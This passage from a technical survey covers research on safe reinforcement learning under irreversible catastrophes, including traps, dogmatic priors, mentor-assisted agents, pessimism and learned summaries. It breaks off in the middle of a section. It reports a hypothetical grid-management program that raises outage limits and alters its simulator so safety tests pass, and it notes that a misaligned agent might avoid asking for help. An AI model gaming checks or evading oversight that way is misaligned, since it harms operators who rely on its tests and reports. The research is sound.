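The result for weak asymptotic optimality is similar but covers only dangers that arise in a lasting fraction of all steps. Cohen and colleagues note that three known agents, including the one based on Thompson sampling, try everything in this way even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption. They tested all three on a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The three agents explored until they fell into traps. Another agent, which left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, did better.

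Incapacitation includes some outcomes that sound harmless. A rower who has landed and can never drown counts as incapacitated, and so does any other agent that has reached permanent safety. The theorem rules out an agent that lives forever while always having a real chance to destroy itself, the way a driver could always crash. Cohen and his co-authors argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every such chance would mean losing much of its ability to act.

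The theorem also depends on how demanding asymptotic optimality is as a standard. The second environment in the proof is far-fetched, since it rewards one particular jump after punishing all the earlier ones. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to do well even there, however improbable the agent considers that environment. An agent allowed to ignore very unlikely environments would not have to jump.

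### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent can ignore them, because it weighs what it might learn against what it might lose. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and his co-authors illustrate why with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and a probability of 1/[2(i + 1)(i + 2)] to each starting time i from 0 upwards. The discount factor is 0.9.

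At time 0, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays. If the agent tries it once and returns to action 0 after a failure, its expected value is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 it gets from never trying, so the best policy must explore at some point. Now suppose it tries action 1 at time 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100 and raises the probability that action 1 will never pay to 102/103. One more attempt after that has a value of at most

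(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so another attempt is not worth the lost reward. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at time 200, an agent that never tries it again gets half the attainable reward for the rest of its life. That agent fails the test of asymptotic optimality, but if action 1 had been a jump off a cliff, it would still be alive.

How much risk such an agent accepts depends on the stakes. In a simpler version where action 1 yields a reward either immediately or never, trying it once is worthwhile if the probability of a reward is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a failed attempt is fatal instead of wasting one step, the threshold rises to 50%. The agent will still risk death at slightly better than even odds, because success doubles its reward.

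### Dogmatic priors

This caution is only as good as the prior behind it. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, by making it afraid of everything else. Take a computable policy π and an ordinary mixture ξ. Then construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic mixture is

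ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent deviates, it expects a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above ε from π. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to permanent loss, and it will keep following a policy that earns 2% of the maximum.

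Suppose a rower has such a prior in favour of going straight on. His discount factor is 0.99, he earns 1 per step until he reaches a waterfall, and the last place to land is five steps above it. Even if the ordinary part of his beliefs correctly predicts the fall, at the last landing place going on is worth 0.049 and landing seems to him to be worth less than 0.01, so he rows past. His expected value falls to 0.01 only when he is one step from the edge, well inside the dead end.

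His prior may well contain the true river, so a grain of truth is not enough to save him. He could discover his mistake only by disobeying once, and given his beliefs he never will. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but this does not mean it learns the results of actions it avoids. A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent safe if π happens to be safe.

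The construction depends on the threat of a trap. In ergodic MDPs, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon grows without limit becomes asymptotically optimal whatever its prior. An agent that looks only one step ahead is also immune, because it ignores permanent loss. The problem does not depend on the details of AIXI. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to sets of candidate environments that do not contain their own mixture. The extended proof pairs every environment with a version that punishes disobedience and gives that version far more weight.

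Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the choice of universal Turing machine (roughly, the programming language), and the dogmatic prior corresponds to one such choice. At ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out a natural machine mathematically and found that his method had no solution. Later work on agents that predict their own actions raises a related problem, in which the agent holds a dogmatic belief about itself.

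### Agents that forget their catastrophes

Unlike these agents, which remember everything, the neural networks that researchers trained to play video games in the mid-2010s could forget, and some repeated fatal mistakes they had already learned to avoid. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues ran experiments on deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action with a neural network trained on a store of recent experience. After a DQN learns to avoid a danger, new experience gradually replaces the records of that danger, and nothing in the training then stops the network from returning to it. A larger penalty for catastrophe does not solve this, because the penalty is part of those records and disappears with them.

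Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and the reward equals the position. Going beyond either end is fatal. A good policy climbs and turns back before the edge. The DQN soon learned this, but with further training it began always moving right, and it kept dying periodically. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, it ended up failing at a constant rate.

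*Trial without Error* found the same pattern with another learning algorithm in Pong. After an agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action continued to vary between one in a billion and three in ten. In a version where an overseer blocked these actions, the agent kept attempting them until the researchers set its learning rate to zero.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. They train it on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, which they store separately, and they never discard the dangerous ones. The agent subtracts λ times the predicted probability from its learning target. They prove that with a perfect predictor this lowers the average reward by at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in dangerous states. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with this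 addition stopped dying within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, a predictor trained on the last five steps before each failure sometimes detected the danger only when the pole could no longer be saved. Training on the last 20 steps worked better. In the Atari game Asteroids, the method raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest it raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

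These networks were small by current standards. The remedy addresses only forgetting, because the second network learns what is dangerous from the agent's own deaths and so cannot help the agent avoid a kind of catastrophe it has not yet experienced.

### Whether the world gives enough warning

One response to the negative results is to study only environments where an agent can learn about a danger before reaching it. One proposed condition is that the agent can learn in stages. A cautious learner first explores for T₀ steps, with a small risk ε₀ of falling into a trap at each step. A more powerful learner then uses what the first one found to keep its own risk per step at a small ε₁, and so on. The total risk is at most the sum of εᵢTᵢ over all stages. For example, three stages of 10,000 steps each, with a risk of one in 10 million per step, have a total risk of at most 0.3%.

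Supporters of this idea think the real world may be roughly like that. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, the effects of most actions fade, and small systems often behave like large ones, so an agent can test an idea safely on a small scale. Evolution has worked by trial and error for billions of years without destroying all life. People also know enough about nuclear war to avoid it without first fighting one.

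Critics answer that most species have died out, and that people had to foresee the effects of nuclear war and of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer because experimenting would have been too dangerous. Evolution's record is also weak evidence, since nobody would be left to observe a world where evolution had gone wrong. Critics also doubt that a learner would use its existing knowledge as sensibly as people do. A learner that used Thompson sampling and assigned a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would start a nuclear war in 5% of its trials.

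An agent also cannot confirm the condition from its own experience. For every environment that gives warning of its dangers, there is another that is identical up to some point and then contains a trap without warning. Ten thousand safe steps fit both environments equally well if the trap comes later, so the agent has to rely on its prior, as in the two-environment problem.

Cohen and his co-authors draw the harsher conclusion about assuming ergodicity, meaning that every mistake is reversible. An algorithm that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise usually does only slightly worse, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail completely, because it was designed to disregard irreversible mistakes. They compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to keep the surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck, until the child knows enough to judge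 which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

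## Avoiding irreversible mistakes with help or caution: 2019 to 2026

An agent can learn about traps before it encounters them, with help from someone who already knows how to avoid them. In the two-environment problem, no policy that relies on trial and error does well in both environments, but an agent does well in both if it can watch a knowledgeable person make the first choice. Since 2019, researchers have worked out how much help an agent needs and how good the helper has to be.

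### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, derived a regret bound for an agent that has only one life in a world with traps. The agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place while it watches. The advisor has to be "sane", which requires two things in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best value attainable in the long run.
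- The advisor takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above some ε.

Someone who picks at random among safe actions can meet both conditions, so an agent that always delegates may stay safe but earn little.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one combines a transition rule with a policy for the advisor that is sane under that rule. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before taking an action, it checks that action against every hypothesis it still considers. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the action may lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

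Suppose a rower repeatedly comes to the same kind of fork and lets the advisor choose the branch. Under one hypothesis, the left branch is best and the advisor takes it 10% of the time. Under the other, the left branch ends in a waterfall and the advisor never takes it. If the advisor goes left once, the rower can rule out the waterfall and go left himself from then on. If the advisor goes right 44 times in a row, the odds that the left branch is safe fall by a factor of about 100. Each delegation gives the agent evidence, and the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

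The agent can take a ruinous action only if it has dropped the true hypothesis, which happens with a probability of at most ηN. With 10 hypotheses and η = 0.001, that is 1%. A lower threshold is safer but requires more delegation. With suitable settings, the share of attainable reward that the agent loses is at most a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t measures the cost of recoverable mistakes. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times as long, this bound falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The number of hypotheses matters far more. Going from 10 to 100 requires an effective horizon two million times as long to keep the same bound.

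The "never" in the definition of sanity is also a strict requirement, because the agent treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it. If an advisor takes a fatal action once in a million decisions, the agent's check will approve that action, and the agent may choose it far more often than the advisor does.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's result requires a finite list of states and hypotheses, but a driver rarely meets exactly the same traffic twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore studied an agent that must transfer what it learns from one situation to similar ones. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do.

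Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round, so the chance of surviving every round is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 per round, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and a 99% chance requires a payoff of about 0.99999 per round. The agent never observes these payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely does not learn how likely he was to crash. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's.

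To connect similar situations, they assume what they call local generalization:

|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here p(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action, and L is a constant. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, its chance of survival in that round is lower than the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Without such an assumption, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and an agent provably can't reliably avoid every such departure, even if the mentor's policy is easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

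Even with this assumption, a mentor is not always enough. Their proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections and randomly sets which action is safe in each section, independently of the others. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, two actions and L = 1. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, which shrinks to zero at the edges of the section. The agent faces a million random inputs but asks only 1,000 times, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses, or 450,000 actions, will be wrong, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is certain to survive. More generally, if the share of rounds in which an agent asks approaches zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

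The example is hopeless because the mentor's choice in one section reveals nothing about the next. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They give two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule brakes for a far obstacle and not for a near one. This version also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places.
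- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best learner. This version allows any sequence of inputs.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. In each round, it draws a policy according to these weights. Before carrying out the proposed action, it checks whether the mentor took that action on an earlier input within a set distance of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor. Learning from the answers limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance rule limits the harm when it does. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

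### From separate rounds to irreversible dynamics

This model compares agent and mentor on the same inputs, so it leaves out mistakes that merely lead to worse situations later. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to MDPs with irreversible actions, no restarts and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor now start in the same state and go their own ways. The proof has three steps, each of which turns one guarantee into another:

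1. Start with a learner that sees the right answer after every decision. Let it ask at random times only, k times on average, and learn from those answers. If it makes at most R(k) mistakes in k rounds with full feedback, it now makes at most (T/k) · R(k) in T rounds on average.
2. Add the rule of asking whenever no similar case lies within a distance ε. Each remaining mistake then adds a risk of at most Lε.
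3. Run the same agent in an MDP. Its expected total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its total added risk from step 2.

The last step works because an agent that departs from the mentor rarely, and only where this hardly changes the next state, reaches nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. This matters more for survival than the bound on reward does, because an agent whose regret grows more slowly than T could still be certain to die shortly before the end of the run. The argument about states rules that out, since the agent's probability of being in a catastrophic state exceeds the mentor's by at most the total added risk, which goes to zero as T grows.

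However, progress can be extremely slow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall like T^(−1/(2n+2)). To bring both down to 1%, an agent that describes its situation with one number (n = 1) needs 100 million steps, and one that uses ten numbers (n = 10) needs 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of steps, because the agent would not have to ask questions across the whole space.

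This agent is also only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, while Kosoy's agent can eventually do much better than its advisor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of crashing, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the system.

### Judging what is similar

The distance between situations does not have to be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure would place the two images far apart.

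The assumption is stronger for MDPs, because copying the mentor's action from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same next states as the action the mentor would take in the current state. A mentor who drives past a rock on whichever side is closer breaks this condition even if both sides are safe, because he steers in opposite directions from two almost identical positions in front of the rock. A suitable measure would have to place those positions far apart too, and the agent would have to compute the distances without error.

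Existing programs are far from this. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent call an expert when it detected an unfamiliar situation, but several established detection methods did no better than calling at random. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of calling at each step. This helped because an agent that had missed the coin kept running until it called, but the call would have come too late if the wall had been fatal.

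An agent without a mentor can still be cautious if it has a fallback policy known to be safe, like the backups in shielding methods. Plaut describes an agent, developed with Sarah Liaw, that either acts on a policy it learned in training or abstains, which earns 0. Acting may earn a positive reward or a very large negative one. The agent acts only in situations close enough to its training, and it allows a greater distance if it has a longer run ahead. Its regret grows more slowly than T if situations arise independently and rewards change gradually with distance, because a slightly bad result is then a sign of worse ones further out, which it would not be if rewards dropped suddenly, as at a cliff edge.

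Language models can abstain in a cruder way, by quitting a task whenever they cannot rule out harm. In another experiment that Plaut describes, 12 models used tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks. Instructing them to quit in such cases raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The researchers did not test whether simply telling the models to be careful would have worked as well.

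### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead builds caution into the agent's planning and needs no measure of similarity. The agent collects its candidate environments, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across this set. Robust MDPs also maximize worst-case expected reward, but here the set comes from the agent's beliefs, and an environment may depend on the whole history.

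Such an agent would hardly explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the modeled mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Let ν_E be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and let w(ν_E) be its prior weight. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause E for the first time is at most

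(1 − β)/w(ν_E)

Until E happens, ν_E makes the same predictions as the true environment, so observations cannot distinguish the two. While ν_E stays in the plausible set, any plan that causes E at once has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either prefers another plan or defers to the mentor. The dogmatic prior used the same kind of untested threat to keep an agent on one policy. Here the threats cover every sufficiently simple unprecedented event, so the designer does not have to list the bad ones.

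The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1% and ν_E has a millionth of that, because its program is 20 bits longer. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires the plausible set to cover all but one ten-billionth of the agent's belief. If the mentor acts alone for long enough at the start, the weight of the true environment can rise to nearly 1, and the set then needs to cover only all but one hundred-millionth of the belief.

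The theorem also allows E to happen while the mentor is in control. If E is going over a waterfall, an agent could row into a dead end, where going over is unavoidable, and then hand the mentor the oars. Excluding this requires applying the theorem to the event of entering the dead end. That works if one of the agent's candidate environments can detect dead ends, but such an environment needs a more complex program and probably has a lower prior weight.

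In return for this protection, the agent gives up several things:

- It avoids beneficial events without precedent as well as harmful ones, unless the mentor causes them first.
- No computer can run it except with very simple sets of environments, and the true environment has to be in the set.
- Its value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and it asks less and less often, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes.
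- The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current history, so it does not count the cost of earlier mistakes.

But the agent can outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

### When the objective is wrong

Most of the limits in earlier sections concern catastrophes that score badly on the agent's own objective. A driver who wants to avoid a crash benefits from better sight, a better model, stronger brakes and more time to think. If a catastrophe scores well on the objective, the same improvements help the agent bring it about.

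Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe will be the usual result when a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Their example is a program that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the program raises the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A program that acted at random would be unlikely to do as much damage.

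They compare two agents that lack information in different ways. One follows a policy chosen without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other understands its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective, which could mean rearranging the world into something useless to people. They assume the second outcome is far worse and call performance catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of the two outcomes.

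Their theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/q) · D(V† ‖ V̄)

V† is the threshold, and V̄ is the value from maximising the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are V† and V̄. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and q is the largest of these averages. The factor 1/q appears because the designer does not know which good outcomes will be possible and so has to describe many alternatives.

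The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises its given objective. It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and that what is possible gives no information about what people want. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups.

The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, V̄ = 0.001 and q = 1 in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because describing a single outcome may take terabytes. The formula would give that much only if V̄ were below 1 divided by a number with trillions of digits. The bound is also weaker when outcomes are grouped broadly. If people care mainly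 about whether the grid stays up, and a capable agent can nearly always keep it up, q is close to 1. The theorem states the danger precisely but does not establish that real objectives meet its conditions.

To protect against this, they propose limiting how strongly the agent optimises. They use Ortega and Braun's formula, which weighs expected reward against distance from a default, with λ in place of β. They prove that even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the default at some λ above 0, if the default includes policies of unequal value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

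Suppose the default is a random choice among 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 are useful, with a true value of 0.6 and a score of 1 on the flawed objective. Another 499 are useless but harmless, with a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0. The last policy causes a catastrophe by exploiting a loophole, and has a true value of 0 but a score of 2.

| λ | Chance of catastrophe | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
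| 0 | 0.1% | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.571 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.581 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.463 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.013 |

Of these settings, λ = 2 gives the highest average value, but it makes a catastrophe about 13 times as likely as the default does. A designer who sets the limit by average value would therefore choose too much capability if the catastrophe is permanent. The limit also protects the agent only when the default is harmless, and it kills the driver who carries on towards an obstacle unless he thinks.

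Limiting an agent's capability also reduces what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts and people respond. Their theorem does not cover that case, or agents that imitate a person's actions, such as Plaut and colleagues' agent, which never uses its rewards. Cohen and Hutter's agent does maximise reward, but their safety theorem holds even if an unprecedented event would actually earn a high reward, because the agent's worst plausible model predicts a reward of 0 after it.

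Both of those agents have to be built to ask for help. An agent that already pursues the wrong objective might avoid asking, since the answer could interfere with that objective. Plaut accepts this objection and proposes using requests for help during training rather than as a check on a finished system. The designer would make the agent uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask.

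## Agents that predict their own next internal state: 2022 to 2026

An agent decides whether to brake, turn back or ask for help based on what it remembers of its past. An exact belief state retains everything relevant to the decision, but the agent needs the true probabilities to calculate it. Learning agents usually lack these, so they compress their history into a summary of fixed size, such as 50 numbers, and learn what to put in it. One way to learn this is self-prediction, which here means that the agent predicts its own next summary, not its own actions.

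### What a summary must keep

Let h be the agent's history and z = φ(h) its summary, where the function φ is called the encoder. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give two conditions for a good summary, which must hold for every history h and action a:

- Reward prediction: E[r | h, a] = R(z, a)
- Self-prediction: P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

Here r is the next reward, z′ is the next summary, and R is a function of the current summary z and the action. Once the agent has z, the rest of its history does not improve its prediction of r or z′. If both conditions hold exactly, the agent can plan as well from summaries alone as from its full history.

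Suppose a driver sets out on a 100 km trip. His brakes are faulty on 1 trip in 1,000, and when they are, a dashboard light comes on briefly at the start. He then drives 99 km on flat road without braking and earns 1 per kilometre. At the end he reaches a steep hill. Driving down it earns 10 if the brakes work and kills him if they don't, and stopping at the top earns 0.

His summary has to contain the distance he has travelled and whether the light came on. It can leave out the songs on the radio. At the top of the hill, he needs to know whether the light came on to predict his reward. One kilometre earlier, the reward is 1 either way, so he could forget the light if he only had to predict reward. But he also has to predict his next summary, which will include whether the light came on, so his current summary has to include it too. The same argument applies at every earlier kilometre, back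 to the start of the trip.

Self-prediction alone is not enough either. A summary that never changes satisfies it perfectly and contains nothing.

Now suppose his summary contains only the distance. It is then the same with or without the light, and both conditions still hold exactly for 99 km. He first predicts wrongly at the hill, where he expects a 0.1% chance of death on every trip. Unless death carries a penalty of more than about 10,000, going down maximises his expected reward. He then dies on every trip that began with a warning, so his chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 37%, while a driver who remembers the light always survives.

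### How errors in a summary reduce value

Jayakumar Subramanian, Amit Sinha, Raihan Seraj and Aditya Mahajan worked out in 2022 what an agent loses if the two conditions hold only approximately. They called such a summary an approximate information state. It has two errors:

- ε is the largest error in the expected reward, for any history and action.
- δ is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next summary.

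The proof resembles that of the simulation lemma. At each step, the reward error adds at most ε to the gap between a history's value and the value the agent calculates from its summary. A misplaced probability of δ adds at most γκδ, where κ is the largest difference in value between any two summaries. Adding up these discounted errors over all steps, and doubling the total as before, gives

loss of value ≤ 2(ε + γκδ)/(1 − γ)

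Accurate self-prediction matters far more when some state is catastrophic. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both errors equal 0.001. Then κ can be as high as 100, and the loss is at most 20 out of 100, with 0.2 from the reward error and 19.8 from the error in predicting the next summary. If no state is much worse than any other, so that κ is only 5, the loss is at most 1.2.

The bound also applies to the chance of death if the agent receives a reward of −1 for dying and 0 for everything else, without discounting, so that κ is at most 1. If both errors are 0.0001, the agent's chance of dying within 100 steps exceeds the lowest achievable chance by at most about 4 percentage points. Lowering this limit to one in a million requires errors of about 1 in 400 million.

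These figures apply only if ε and δ hold for every history, however rare. For the driver who forgets the light, δ is 0.999, so the bound provides no guarantee.

### The worst-case version

Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, replace probabilities with sets of possible outcomes. Their agent tries to minimize the largest penalty it could incur at any single step under any possible disturbance. They argue that minimizing an expected penalty is inadequate when a system must be safe on every run, and accept that their approach makes decisions more conservative.

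The two errors change accordingly. At step t, εₜ is the largest error in the worst possible cost. δₜ compares the set of next summaries that the full history allows with the set that the current summary allows. It is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. The extra worst-case cost is at most 2α₀, which the agent finds by working backwards from the last step, T:

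αₜ = max(εₜ, αₜ₊₁ + Lₜ₊₁δₜ), with αₜ₊₁ = 0 at t = T

L measures how fast the worst-case cost can change as the summary changes. Errors in predicting the next summary add up over time, but cost errors do not, because only the largest cost counts. Dave and colleagues therefore recommend reducing summary errors first.

Rounding is a simple way to make an approximate summary. Suppose a car's cost is its distance from the centre of its lane, and its summary rounds its position to within 2.5 mm. If all the rates of change are 1, their formulas give ε = 0.005 m and δ = 0.01 m. Over 100 steps, α₀ is 1.005 m, so rounding adds at most 2.01 m to the worst deviation. If the best possible controller never strays more than 0.5 m and the road ends 3 m from the centre, the car is certain to stay on the road. Over 200 steps, the bound allows a deviation of 4.5 m, so it no longer guarantees that the car stays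 on the road. The bound is looser still if small differences between summaries can grow. At 10% growth per step, L can rise by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 steps.

The worst-case version suits catastrophe better than the one based on probabilities, provided that disturbances have known limits and some action is always safe. It can make a disaster impossible rather than unlikely, and it gives rare warnings as much weight as common ones. If the driver plans for the worst case with a summary that contains only the distance, he stops at every hill because going down may kill him. He gives up 10 on 999 of every 1,000 trips but survives all 1,000. If every action could be fatal, however, they all have the same worst case, and the agent needs probabilities to choose the least dangerous one.

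This objective also has no discount factor, so a late crash counts in full, unlike in the infinite-horizon version by Dave and colleagues. In that version, the summary must also include the losses the agent may already have incurred, which is simpler if the agent can observe them.

The protection weakens when the agent has to learn the sets from data. Dave and colleagues build each set from the outcomes in recorded runs that share the same history. With 1,000 recorded trips, there is a 37% chance that none includes a brake failure, in which case the set does not contain the crash. One of the two distance measures they propose for training can also weaken the protection, because it averages over the outcomes in a set. Suppose a set has 100 outcomes, and the prediction omits one that lies at a distance of 1 from all the others. The Hausdorff distance is 1, but the average version is 0.01.

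### Why learned summaries collapse

Many learning methods from before 2024 already used some form of self-prediction, often under other names. Ni and colleagues compared about 20 methods and families of methods and found that most of those that learn a compact summary aim for the same two conditions. They also proved that an agent does not need to learn reward prediction separately. If its summary predicts the next summary and gives the correct optimal value Q(z, a) of every action, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

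R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Their algorithm therefore adds only a self-prediction task to an ordinary learning program.

Self-prediction is hard to train because the encoder produces both the prediction's input and its target. Suppose the encoder summarizes a position reading x as a single number, z = wx, where w is a weight that training can change. The agent predicts the next summary as θz and always uses the best θ. Halving w halves every summary, which cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any forecast. Unless the forecasts are already perfect, training shrinks w towards 0 until the summary carries no information, a failure called collapse.

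The usual remedy is to stop the gradient, so training treats the next summary as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. At the best θ, the remaining error is uncorrelated with x. A small change in w on the prediction side alone therefore can't reduce the error, so w keeps its initial value.

Ni and colleagues prove a similar result for summaries of many numbers and for partially observable problems. If the numbers carry distinct information at the start of training, they continue to do so. The proof covers only linear encoders trained in continuous time on self-prediction alone, with a prediction model that is always the best available. The result also guarantees only that the summary keeps its capacity to carry information, not that the information is useful. In the example, w keeps its value whether or not the position matters to any decision.

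### Experiments with learned summaries

Ni and colleagues tested three kinds of summary with the same learning algorithm. The first was trained only to estimate the value of actions, the second also to predict the next summary, and the third to predict the next observation instead.

On four simulated walking and running robots, agents learned much faster with self-prediction than with value estimates alone on all but the most complex robot, a humanoid. Without stopped gradients, the agents earned less reward, and their summaries lost many of their 50 initial independent dimensions during training.

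The researchers then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As they added more, agents that predicted observations had to predict the random numbers too, so they got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own summaries. With 128 random numbers, every method did badly on the four-legged "ant" robot.

The third test used 20 small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns a reward only when it completes the task. Self-prediction again did better than value estimates alone, but predicting observations did best. Stopping the gradient did not always prevent collapse here. Summaries kept their dimensions when the target came from a slowly changing average of past encoders but lost some when it came from the current encoder, although the theorem covers both cases.

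None of these tests measured rare catastrophes, but they do show why self-prediction may miss warnings of them. Self-prediction handles noise well because it can ignore whatever does not affect rewards or later summaries, and a learning program may ignore a warning that rarely matters for the same reason.

Later work has tried to remove noise more directly. In *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) clean the observations with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy data into clean data step by step. They then train the summary to preserve rewards and state changes. They report returns at least 14% higher than those of the other methods they tested in six simulated robot tasks. Higher returns don't show whether the diffusion model would keep a rare warning that resembles sensor noise.

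### Explicit beliefs for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually keep their history as a growing text log. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) replaces this log with an exact belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment. A separate program updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation and gives them to the language model as a table. The prompt leaves out the history itself, so two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same prompt. The model can still choose a bad action, and the program needs the true transition and observation probabilities in advance.

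They tested the design with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a network of six computers, any of which might be vulnerable. One comparison agent received only the latest observation, and another described its beliefs in its own words. Each agent played 40 games of each kind. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

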